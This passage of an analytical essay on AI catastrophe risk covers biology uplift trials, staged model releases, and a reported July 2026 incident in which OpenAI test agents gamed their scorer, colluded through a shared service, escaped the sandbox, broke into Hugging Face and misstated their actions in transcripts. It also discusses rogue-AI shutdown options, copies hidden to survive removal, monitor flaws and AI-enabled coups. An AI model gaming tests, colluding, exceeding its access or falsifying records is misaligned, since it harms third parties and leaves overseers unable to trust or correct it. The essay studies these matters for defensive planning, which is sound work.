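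The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 40% of the AI group and 19% of the others to succeed, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It does suggest that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

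Those models are now old. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Participants also had little training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access to AI never showed it a picture of their work. But the trial gave everyone a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

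Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is much weaker than showing that the models would provide it.

The trial and those decisions don't establish how much AI helps a trained biologist. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more than novices, because they can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. They cite demonstrations in which AI sped up trained researchers' work. Even the same relative gain would raise an expert's chance of success by more percentage points. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, someone who starts with a 5% chance gains two percentage points, while someone who starts with 50% gains twenty. There are far fewer experts than novices, but monitoring only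 for novices would miss the people most likely to succeed.

Screening DNA orders could hinder both. A company that makes DNA compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. This lets defenders guard a few suppliers instead of every person, and otto.barten and Martin point out that it doesn't require AI, so a society could have it in place before AGI arrives. It works only if practically every supplier takes part. If 95% of them screen, an attacker who picks one at random has a 5% chance of avoiding the check, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid it every time. The list also can't include a pathogen that nobody has seen.

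Once a disease is spreading, defenders need to detect it early, design a vaccine quickly and make the vaccine in many places. AI may shorten the design stage considerably, but trials, production and vaccination also take time. Mass vaccination against Covid began in December 2020, about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The air filters and masks Buterin recommends avoid that wait if people already have them.

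### War and automated industry

There is no equivalent of AISI's simulated network or the laboratory trial for war between AI-armed forces. Davidson's view that a robot army would take years to build rests on how long construction takes now, and Kokotajlo's fear that France would lose to one comes from a scenario. otto.barten and Martin think the balance will depend on how quickly defenders can detect an attack and buy equipment, and on whether someone invents a new weapon, but they have no data on any of these.

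Theory can at least say what the argument depends on. Tyre asked how many extra drones a less intelligent AI would need to match a more intelligent one. The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of combat during the First World War, in which a force of N units, each with effectiveness e, has a fighting strength of

eN².

Because the model squares the number of units, ten times as many drones can match an enemy whose drones are each a hundred times as effective. This favours defenders, who begin with most of the world's factories. But the model assumes that every unit can fire at every enemy unit and that neither side is taken by surprise. A more intelligent attacker would try to avoid that kind of battle.

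Automated industry could also remove the defenders' lead in numbers. If an attacker starts with a thousandth of the defenders' industry and the defenders do not expand, the attacker needs ten doublings to catch up. That takes ten years if robot factories double every year, five years if they double every six months, and ten months if they double every month. The doubling time is a guess, because no industry has ever built itself without people. Defenders would have years to notice the factories if the doubling time is long, but they could lose the war through a small oversight if it is very short.

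### How long a head start lasts

A developer can give selected defenders a **head start** by releasing a new model only to them, so that they can start fixing the vulnerabilities it finds before attackers get a similar model. This was the purpose of Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in May 2026 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing a model like Mythos Preview.

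It expected six to eighteen months to pass before another company released a model with similar hacking skills. About three weeks after the announcement, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 came close (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). OpenAI can still monitor its customers and block those it suspects, so it matters more when people can download a comparable model. Open-weight models trail by four to seven months, which AISI describes as time for defenders to prepare. With that lag, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November 2026, but AISI does not claim that the lag holds for such a large jump in ability.

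| Time defenders may have | Time defences need |
|---|---|
| About 3 weeks, until a rival company comes close | 2 weeks on average to write a fix for a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found |
| 4 to 7 months, until open-weight models catch up | 43 days (median) for an organisation to complete a repair |
| 6 to 18 months, Anthropic's original estimate of its lead | About 11 months from genetic sequence to mass vaccination, in the case of Covid |

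Writing and installing the fix for one serious flaw takes about two months, well within the four to seven months but much longer than three weeks. Fixing thousands of flaws takes longer because maintainers have a backlog of reports. In November, they had nearly 4,900 reports from Anthropic not yet marked as fixed. VulnCheck saw an average of 63 flaws credited to Anthropic published each month, and at that rate the backlog would take more than six years to clear. Many of the reports will turn out to be false or trivial, and AI may learn to write most of the fixes. Unless it does, each new model will begin another head start before defenders have finished fixing the flaws from the last one.

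Defenders have less leeway in biology. A head start of four to seven months is shorter than the time it took to get a Covid vaccine, so defenders would mainly use it to install protection that works against many diseases. It would also be too short to replace a country's insecure software or refit its buildings. Seth Herd, commenting on otto.barten and Martin's analysis, thinks such defences can work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that invents and plans far better than people. He therefore expects them to provide months or years of extra time.

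A head start also helps only those who receive the model and can fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Glasswing began with about 50 partners, while attackers can target any hospital or water company that is behind on its software updates. If the newest model is itself misaligned, restricting its release gives defenders no head start, because the model is the most capable attacker.

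## Finding and stopping an AI that is out of control

When prevention fails and an AI is already acting outside anyone's control, people must notice that something is wrong, identify the system responsible, isolate it, remove it and recover from the damage. Security teams follow much the same steps after an ordinary computer break-in. An AI running as many copies on many machines would make each step harder.

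| Step | What people need | What an AI with many copies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Monitoring of the right machines, and staff who act on alarms | Spread its activity so thinly that each machine looks almost normal |
| Identify | Reliable records from every organisation involved | Work through stolen accounts and other firms' computers, or alter the records |
| Isolate | The power to cut off every machine it uses at about the same time | Carry on from any machine that stays connected |
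| Remove | Good evidence that no copy or hidden way back remains | Leave dormant copies that start again later |
| Recover | Clean backups, spare equipment, and people who can manage without AI | Return during the repairs |

The fullest record of these steps in practice is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The July attack

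OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment without internet access. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents given those tasks looked for a way to cheat and found that they could leave one another messages through an internal service they all used.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

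One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that could have spoiled their own results, just to gather information for the group. The agents had different tasks but a common interest in fooling the scorer, so giving agents separate tasks is not enough to prevent collusion.

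The agents expected the scorer to check how they reached their answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

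The attack is weak evidence about an AI that is determined to survive. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The agents were acting to get a good score rather than to gain freedom. Because the model ran at OpenAI, the company could stop the agents by stopping the tests. The attack was already winding down before OpenAI knew of it, because many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish.

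The attack is much better evidence about the people who were supposed to be watching. One of the investigators called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last, on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

### How long it took to notice

The break-in at Hugging Face was one of several episodes over ten weeks. OpenAI learned of some of them quickly and of others late.

| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI knew | Who noticed first | When it became public |
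|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | 12 to 26 May | About 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | August |
| Took control of a shared internal service | 26 June | 27 June (suspicious activity), 5 July (the takeover) | OpenAI's monitoring tools | August |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) |
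| Gained wide control of OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tools | August |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to realise that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched its data. Two days later, an alarm led OpenAI to the answer. Agents had set it off by what they did to OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If they had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

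The delay between observing the activity and understanding it was even longer. A team had observed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, about eight weeks before OpenAI made the connection. On 27 June, staff investigated unusual scanning of the research network and traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills. The staff on call advised that the test could continue.

Staff discovered the takeover on 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the shared service. They disconnected the service, rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew about, but the leaders of incident response still did not realise that agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next morning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that the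 company missed or failed to act on.

So OpenAI was better at raising alarms than at judging what they meant. That judgement was harder than it looks in hindsight, because agents in training often try odd things, and a company that stopped work at every alarm would get little done. OpenAI also says the behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, so no single team had the expertise to recognise it.

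OpenAI has since decided that staff should pause the work after the most serious alarms unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alarms come from AI monitors that read the agents' reasoning and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. OpenAI is also building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers. It claims that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, the company had already studied that attack when it made the claim, and detection depends on models continuing to reveal their plans in their reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra does less than its predecessor.

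### Working out whose AI it is

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had attacked it, but its records did not show which model was behind the system. It pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and reported the intrusion to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

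Each company had held half of the evidence for days, and they solved the problem by sharing it. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face recognised some of them as credentials it had already replaced after the attack, and it had also found the address of one of OpenAI's internal services.

Jenkins and colleagues expect this difficulty to be common. An agent may combine one company's model with a second company's software and a third's tools, so the records an investigator needs often belong to someone else. They argue that a person overseeing an agent needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, but they did not understand the situation.

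Five years into AGI, the victim of an attack might have to ask eighty groups whether their AI was responsible, and some would have reason to deny it. If the attacker were an open-weight model running on stolen computers, no developer would have records that could identify it.

The records may also be false. The July agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, so they researched extensively how to edit or delete them. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents misstated some of what they did. All of these falsifications were small, but the agents were trying to fool a test, and an AI trying to hide from the police would have more to gain from falsifying its records.

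The roughly 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, were also far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. It would have to establish whether the agents under investigation had deceived people, what in their training had caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedy dealt with that cause. People responding to an attack have to decide what to switch off long before they know any of this.

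### Clearing it out

OpenAI was well placed to remove its agents because it owned the machines and could switch off the model. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July the company believed it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found another version running with little traffic.

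Material that agents left behind could help other agents even if the first ones were no longer running. On 19 July, agents running a different model in a different test came across material from the earlier attack and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents had also stored files in an account at an outside firm and used a machine belonging to another firm's customer as a base, so OpenAI needed other companies' help to find everything.

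Removing an AI that copies itself would be much harder. Suppose it has N copies, each search finds a share q of them, and the survivors multiply g-fold before the next search. After k rounds, the expected number of copies is

N × (g(1 − q))ᵏ.

The number of copies shrinks only if the fraction found in each search, q, is greater than 1 − 1/g, where g is the factor by which the copies multiply between searches. If they double, each search has to find more than half of them, and if they multiply tenfold, more than 90%. If they do not multiply, searches that each find 99% would reduce 10,000 copies to 100, then to 1, and then probably to none.

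That calculation assumes that every copy has the same chance of being found. If one copy in 1,000 sits on a machine that nobody can search, ten of the 10,000 remain after any number of searches. One surviving copy that doubled every week would become 10,000 again in just over 13 weeks. Copies would also multiply during any delay before the search began. At that rate, an AI would have about 2.4 times as many copies after nine days, and 256 times as many after eight weeks.

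To multiply like this, an AI has to copy its trained parameters out of the developer's computers, find machines powerful enough to run them, and keep using those machines without anyone noticing. The agents in July did a small part of this when they used other people's accounts and ran commands on other people's machines. But the model sending the commands stayed at OpenAI, so the attack does not show that an AI can reproduce itself.

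Advanced AI's need for powerful machines is probably the best protection at present, but it is temporary, because models that fit on a consumer's graphics card soon catch up with the frontier. An AGI that only a data centre could run in the first year might run on home computers well before the fifth. It could also spread without escaping if someone stole it or its developer released it openly.

### A plan with three levels

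Plans for such an emergency are recent, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out one of the more complete ones. It covers two kinds of incident in which regaining control is extremely costly. In an adversarial incident, an AI works against the people trying to stop it. In an accidental one, nobody intends harm, but many AIs interact too quickly for people to follow, or society has come to depend on AIs that it can no longer direct.

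For accidents, he proposes circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when the stock market falls or the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Against an adversary, he recommends escalating in deliberate steps, each of which stays in force until people have verified that the threat is gone. Both remedies come in three classes, according to how much disruption they cause.

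| Class | Against an AI that resists | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most about one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AIs that counter it | Automatic off switches, sealed environments, compulsory human checks |
| 1: restrictions on important infrastructure | Shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, controls on computing power |
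| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting off electricity and factories, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across many countries, disconnection of infrastructure across borders |

OpenAI's response in July was class 0 on this scale. A circuit breaker should also disconnect things if it fails, so that an AI gains nothing by disabling it. Gruetzemacher thinks governments and companies could install breakers for the lower classes now, with little political difficulty. He generally advises against automatic breakers for class 2, because a false alarm would itself be a disaster.

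Shutting down infrastructure hurts the people the shutdown is meant to protect. If a network is down for days, food and medicines may stop reaching shops and hospitals. A long power cut kills people who rely on medical equipment. Under Gruetzemacher's rule, leaders should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause.

The rule is hard to apply in time. Let q be the chance that the danger is real, s the chance that a shutdown would stop it, L the loss if nothing stops it, and C the harm the shutdown does. A shutdown is worth ordering if

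qsL > C.

As leaders wait, evidence comes in and raises q, their estimate of the chance that the danger is real, but the AI also spreads, which lowers s, the chance that a shutdown would work. Suppose the loss would be six times as bad as the shutdown, so that a shutdown is justified only if qs is more than about 17%. On the first day, leaders see a 20% chance that the danger is real, and a shutdown would work 90% of the time, so qs is 18% and a shutdown is justified. By the ninth day they are 95% sure, but a shutdown would work only 15% of the time, so qs is 14% and a shutdown is no longer justified. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a problem with Gruetzemacher's demand for very high confidence before a class 2 shutdown. He admits that such confidence may not come quickly.

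One solution is to lower C in advance. Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare for shutdowns by securing supplies of food, medicine and backup power. Leaders who know that the country can survive a shutdown can order one on weaker evidence, and therefore earlier. He also hopes that this preparation would deter an AI from attempting a takeover, because the AI could be less sure of succeeding. This is more speculative because, as he notes, an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon may take large risks anyway.

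He also wants to protect the ability to shut systems down. Power stations would keep physical switches that nobody can override through a computer, and robots would stop working unless they regularly received permission from equipment under human control. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that apply even to a superintelligence, so people would not need to outwit it. They would not stop it from persuading someone to use these controls or to leave them alone.

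The plan's largest gap is that Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out how to detect an incident and verify what it is. In July those two steps took weeks, while stopping the tests took hours. He also says little about international coordination, though no country could alone contain an AI that had spread across borders.

### If the AI has spread around the world

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, RAND researcher Vermeer (2025) asks what the United States could do on its own and at short notice in the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread across the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe.

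| Option | How it would work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space damage electronics and power grids on the ground | Very uncertain effect, enormous damage to people, risk of nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | Operators disrupt the systems that direct traffic, or cut physical connections | Would slow the AI's spread, but is very hard to do, unlikely to be complete and harmful to essential services |
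| Specialised AIs | "Hunter/killer" programs track down the rogue AI, or "digital vermin" compete with it for computing power | More precise, but speculative, and the programs might get out of control too |

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion illustrates how unpromising the options are. One explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering even a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150 explosions. Walls weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings, so the attack might harm the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself. Nobody could find out beforehand without setting off an explosion. To other nuclear powers, it would look exactly like a first strike.

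Gruetzemacher points out that even a partial shutdown of the internet would help, since any disruption makes it harder for the AI's copies to coordinate. But the people fighting the AI also use the internet to compare evidence and send out repairs. OpenAI and Hugging Face could hardly have solved their puzzle in a day without it.

The hunter/killer AI is a last-minute version of the AI police LeCun proposed, and raises the same problem of trust. Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably need as much freedom as the AI it hunts. He would rather use such programs to clear out what remains of the rogue AI after it has been cut off, because they work too slowly to contain it.

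Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective against an AI that has already spread worldwide, that countries have to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing this situation matters most. He left out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres or dividing a network into parts, because they lack global reach. Those measures might work earlier, during what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable AI has just escaped but still depends on a few machines that people can identify.

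Nobody knows how long the window for stopping such an AI would last. If it were a month, OpenAI's nine days in July would have been fast enough, but the eight weeks from the first sighting would have been too long. If it were an afternoon, only an automatic response would be fast enough, and somebody would have to accept the false alarms.

Governments have begun to rehearse such decisions in simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, the agents had taken control of robots, drones and parts of the water and power supply.

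### Switching things back on

After a successful shutdown, people would want the network and the electricity back as soon as possible. If a copy of the AI remained, restoring them would bring back the same danger, and the AI would have learned from its failure. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides parts of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that follows the news and reassembles the AI once the restrictions end. It would be safest to leave the old networks off and replace the equipment, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage had already come close to ending civilisation.

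A simple calculation suggests that he is right. Suppose each further week of searching halves the chance that a copy survives, and the AI's return would be as bad as 100 more weeks of shutdown. If the chance of survival is 8%, another week of searching lowers it by 4 percentage points. That is worth four weeks of shutdown and takes only one, so the search should continue. At 2%, another week lowers the chance by one percentage point, which is worth only the week it takes. Sensible leaders would therefore reconnect while there was still a chance of up to 2% that a copy had survived. If this happened once a year for five years, the chance that an AI returned at least once could reach nearly 10%.

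Recovery is meant to keep a disaster from becoming permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this does not require people to restore the institutions or technology they had before. Gruetzemacher adds that a quick recovery can still be bad if it concentrates power or closes off later choices.

Recovery also depends on skills that people might lose in a world with AGI. Gruetzemacher classes "slow capture" as an accidental incident, in which people rely on AI for years, forget how to do the work themselves and gradually lose the ability to supervise it. A hospital or power company that has run on AI for five years can switch it off for a week while investigators look for a hidden copy only if the organisation has kept enough trained staff and practised working without AI.

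## Whether the measures would be kept up, and who would control them

A power company that trains staff to work without AI pays for the training every year but sees no benefit unless disaster strikes. The same is true of second monitors, spare transformers and engineers who wait for alarms. To stay safe for five years, society has to keep paying for these measures through long stretches in which nothing terrible happens. It also has to trust the people who run the safeguards, because they gain power over everyone else.

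### Why safeguards wear away

A company bears the full cost of its safeguards but only part of the loss they prevent. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 1 in 1,000, which makes it worth $10 billion a year to the world. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so the safeguard is worth at most $1 billion a year to its shareholders. If the safeguard costs $3 billion a year, a company that counts only its own losses will drop it, and a more careful company will have $3 billion less to spend on chips each year than rivals that drop it.

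False alarms wear people down too. In the earlier example, even the filter on physical orders raised ten false alarms for each real one. Staff who have dismissed the last ten alarms will expect, usually correctly, that the next one is false.

Meanwhile, as people depend more on AI, switching it off does more harm, so leaders will wait for stronger evidence before they order a shutdown. Quartz (2026) reported that the median respondent in a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. If that is accurate, such a person would lose three quarters of their usual output during a week without AI.

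Favoured users also get exemptions from safeguards. Armies want models that seldom refuse, and testers need models without their usual limits. The incidents of summer 2026 began with such exemptions. Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, were running without their normal safeguards against hacking because the company was testing them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

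Gradual weakening of the defences does the most damage when AGI is spreading. In the example where the number of groups doubled each year, defenders who stopped 93.5% of catastrophes held the five-year risk to 1%. If they start at that level but the share they miss grows by half each year as budgets shrink, they miss about a third by the fifth year, and the total risk is 3.9%. Two thirds of that risk comes from the fifth year, when the defences are weakest and there are the most groups.

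### What developers did in 2026

In the first half of 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face, several safeguards became weaker. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate protections. It now commits to delay only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. Max Tegmark, who proposed building AI safety on proofs, blamed the companies for the race they now cite as their excuse. He said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. In June, Anthropic argued that a company that pauses alone only changes who leads. It wanted leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another.

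Governments loosened some rules as well. Colorado repealed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, which mainly concerned discrimination, before it took effect and passed a narrower one (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). A Utah bill on the most advanced models failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The federal government moved the other way in June, when President Trump revived a review of new models that he had abolished 17 months earlier. But PPC Land reports that a draft gave officials 90 days for each review, and the final order gave them 30 after the industry objected.

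After the summer's incidents, both leading developers stopped some of their work.

| What stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Part of OpenAI's training, August | Two weeks | OpenAI resumed it |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models, September | About 11 days | OpenAI resumed on 1 October, with internet access cut off |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September | For good | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
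| Early training of Anthropic's next model, November | At least six weeks | Anthropic plans to start in January, if it is satisfied |

These decisions show that developers do stop when they are alarmed. OpenAI scrapped a finished product because the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning. In November, 11 days after its shares began trading and with new investors to please, it also paused the general release of new frontier models and began moving more than 100 further employees, including senior leaders. Its shares rose about 7%, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*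 (2026). One morning's trading proves little, but it counts against the idea that caution always lowers a company's share price.

But the same decisions can also be read as evidence that stops are short and that the developer decides when they end. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, if Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) is right about the length of the second. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every such flaw in its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs when they published their findings in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic will likewise judge for itself in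 January whether it has made enough progress.

Anthropic's chief executive seems to agree that companies should not be left to set their own limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks for a law requiring risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside each company and limits on speed. One limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

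Developers will therefore give up some weeks of work after a scare. Whether they would do so in the third quiet year is less clear, and 2026 offers little evidence because it was not quiet. Amodei describes the November delay as proactive, but it followed months of incidents and protests. The months before July were more like a quiet year, and the rules mostly became looser then. Safety staff may also tire before the danger passes. An OpenAI employee who works on agent safety called the months after the July attack "hell" and wrote that he had missed his sister's wedding, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026).

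### Promises and laws

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. They promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and names no auditors. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in early December the signatories agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for the board committees' first review by the same day.

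An Illinois law requires large developers, from 1 January 2027, to assess catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and protect employees who raise concerns. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. The 72-hour deadline is useful only if the developer knows what its AI has done, and in July OpenAI took nine days to find out. Congress may also override such laws. The proposed FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

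The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In extreme cases it can order a recall. So far it has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins, because the documents they had volunteered did not satisfy it (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In early December it was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that it plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. However, the AI Act exempts some research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers break-ins that happened during tests.

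Laws are harder to drop than promises, but none of these laws requires a developer to stop at a given level of ability. They can also favour the companies they regulate. *Incumbent Advantage*, an essay on the accord, argues that the signatories already have the staff and committees it calls for, while smaller rivals and developers of open-weight models would have to build them if Congress made the accord law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is investigating several of the companies, warns that they may use safety rules as a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

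### Losing influence while every AI obeys

People could keep up every safeguard and still lose control of their future. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions have served people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People who can withhold their work have some influence even without a vote. A general strike stops nearly everything if people do 90% of a country's work, but if they do only 5%, the government can outlast the strikers.

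AI weakens this influence gradually, through decisions that are each sensible. A company replaces its staff with AI because its rivals have done so. The government then collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, and comes to resemble an oil-funded state that can neglect its citizens. AIs also produce more of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape what people want. These changes reinforce one another, because wealth buys political influence and political decisions determine who can grow rich. All of this can happen without any AI disobeying, and filters would not detect it because no single message is dangerous.

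Obedient AIs might warn their owners of the danger and help them find a remedy, but this would not remove the competitive pressure. A manager whose AI explains the danger perfectly still loses business if he alone keeps his human staff. The AIs' help would be more useful where people can act together through a government that still answers to them. They could then tax the income from AI and share it out, or reserve some decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures of this kind, and also want researchers to track how much influence people still have.

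Five years is probably too short for the whole process. By Scott Alexander's estimate, AI will more likely than not still do less than half of all knowledge work by then. But five years may be enough for people to lose the skills and bargaining power they would need to reverse it.

### When the guards take over

Keeping AI in a few supervised places can also leave a few people with too much power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize a state. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to run the country, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plot. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. It would stay secret about once in 23,000 attempts. If AIs did most of the work and only 20 people had to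 know, it would stay secret 82% of the time.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make it possible for a small group to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that openly obey only him. A developer's staff could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and later versions with the same loyalty might be used in the army. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and hack their opponents. The more strictly a country restricts AI, the easier this third route becomes for whoever holds the licence.

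So the safest number of groups with AGI may be neither one nor eighty. Suppose each group adds a yearly risk a of an accident or misuse, and suppose that the risk of a seizure of power is b when one group holds AGI and falls in proportion as more groups can resist. With n groups, the yearly risk is

an + b/n,

which is smallest when n is the square root of b/a. If a is 0.1% and b is 1.6%, the best number is four, with a total risk of 0.8% a year. One group alone carries 1.7%, and eighty carry about 8%. The figures and the shape of the formula are guesses. Much of the quarrel between people who would restrict AI and people who would spread it comes down to whether a or b is larger.

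### Why such a regime might last

Past dictatorships have ended because rulers died and their successors wanted other things, subordinates rebelled, or foreign armies invaded. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove each of these causes. A ruler could store his aims in an AI that understands them in detail and does not age. AI police and soldiers would stay loyal to him. If his regime also controlled the world's weapons, nobody outside could overthrow it. They conclude that such a regime could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

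The claim about millions of years depends on keeping several copies of the AI that holds a regime's aims. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between inspections, and at each inspection the copies vote and the majority repairs the rest. A majority would be corrupted about once in 3,400 inspections with three copies, about once in 100,000 with five, and less often with more.

This works only if the copies fail independently. Voting would not correct a mistake in the original aims or a flaw that all the copies share, just as adding monitors does not help if they all have the same blind spot. The regime would also need AIs that reliably keep the aims they were given, which developers cannot yet build. Permanent tyranny therefore becomes more feasible as alignment improves. A fifty-year lock-in would require far less than Finnveden and colleagues describe, and would still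 seriously harm the people living under it.

### Dividing the power

Nearly all the proposed remedies divide authority, which slows decisions. Suppose three bodies share control of an emergency power, such as shutting down AI chips. Each has a 5% chance of being corrupt when someone wants to abuse the power, and a 10% chance of failing to answer within an hour when the power is needed.

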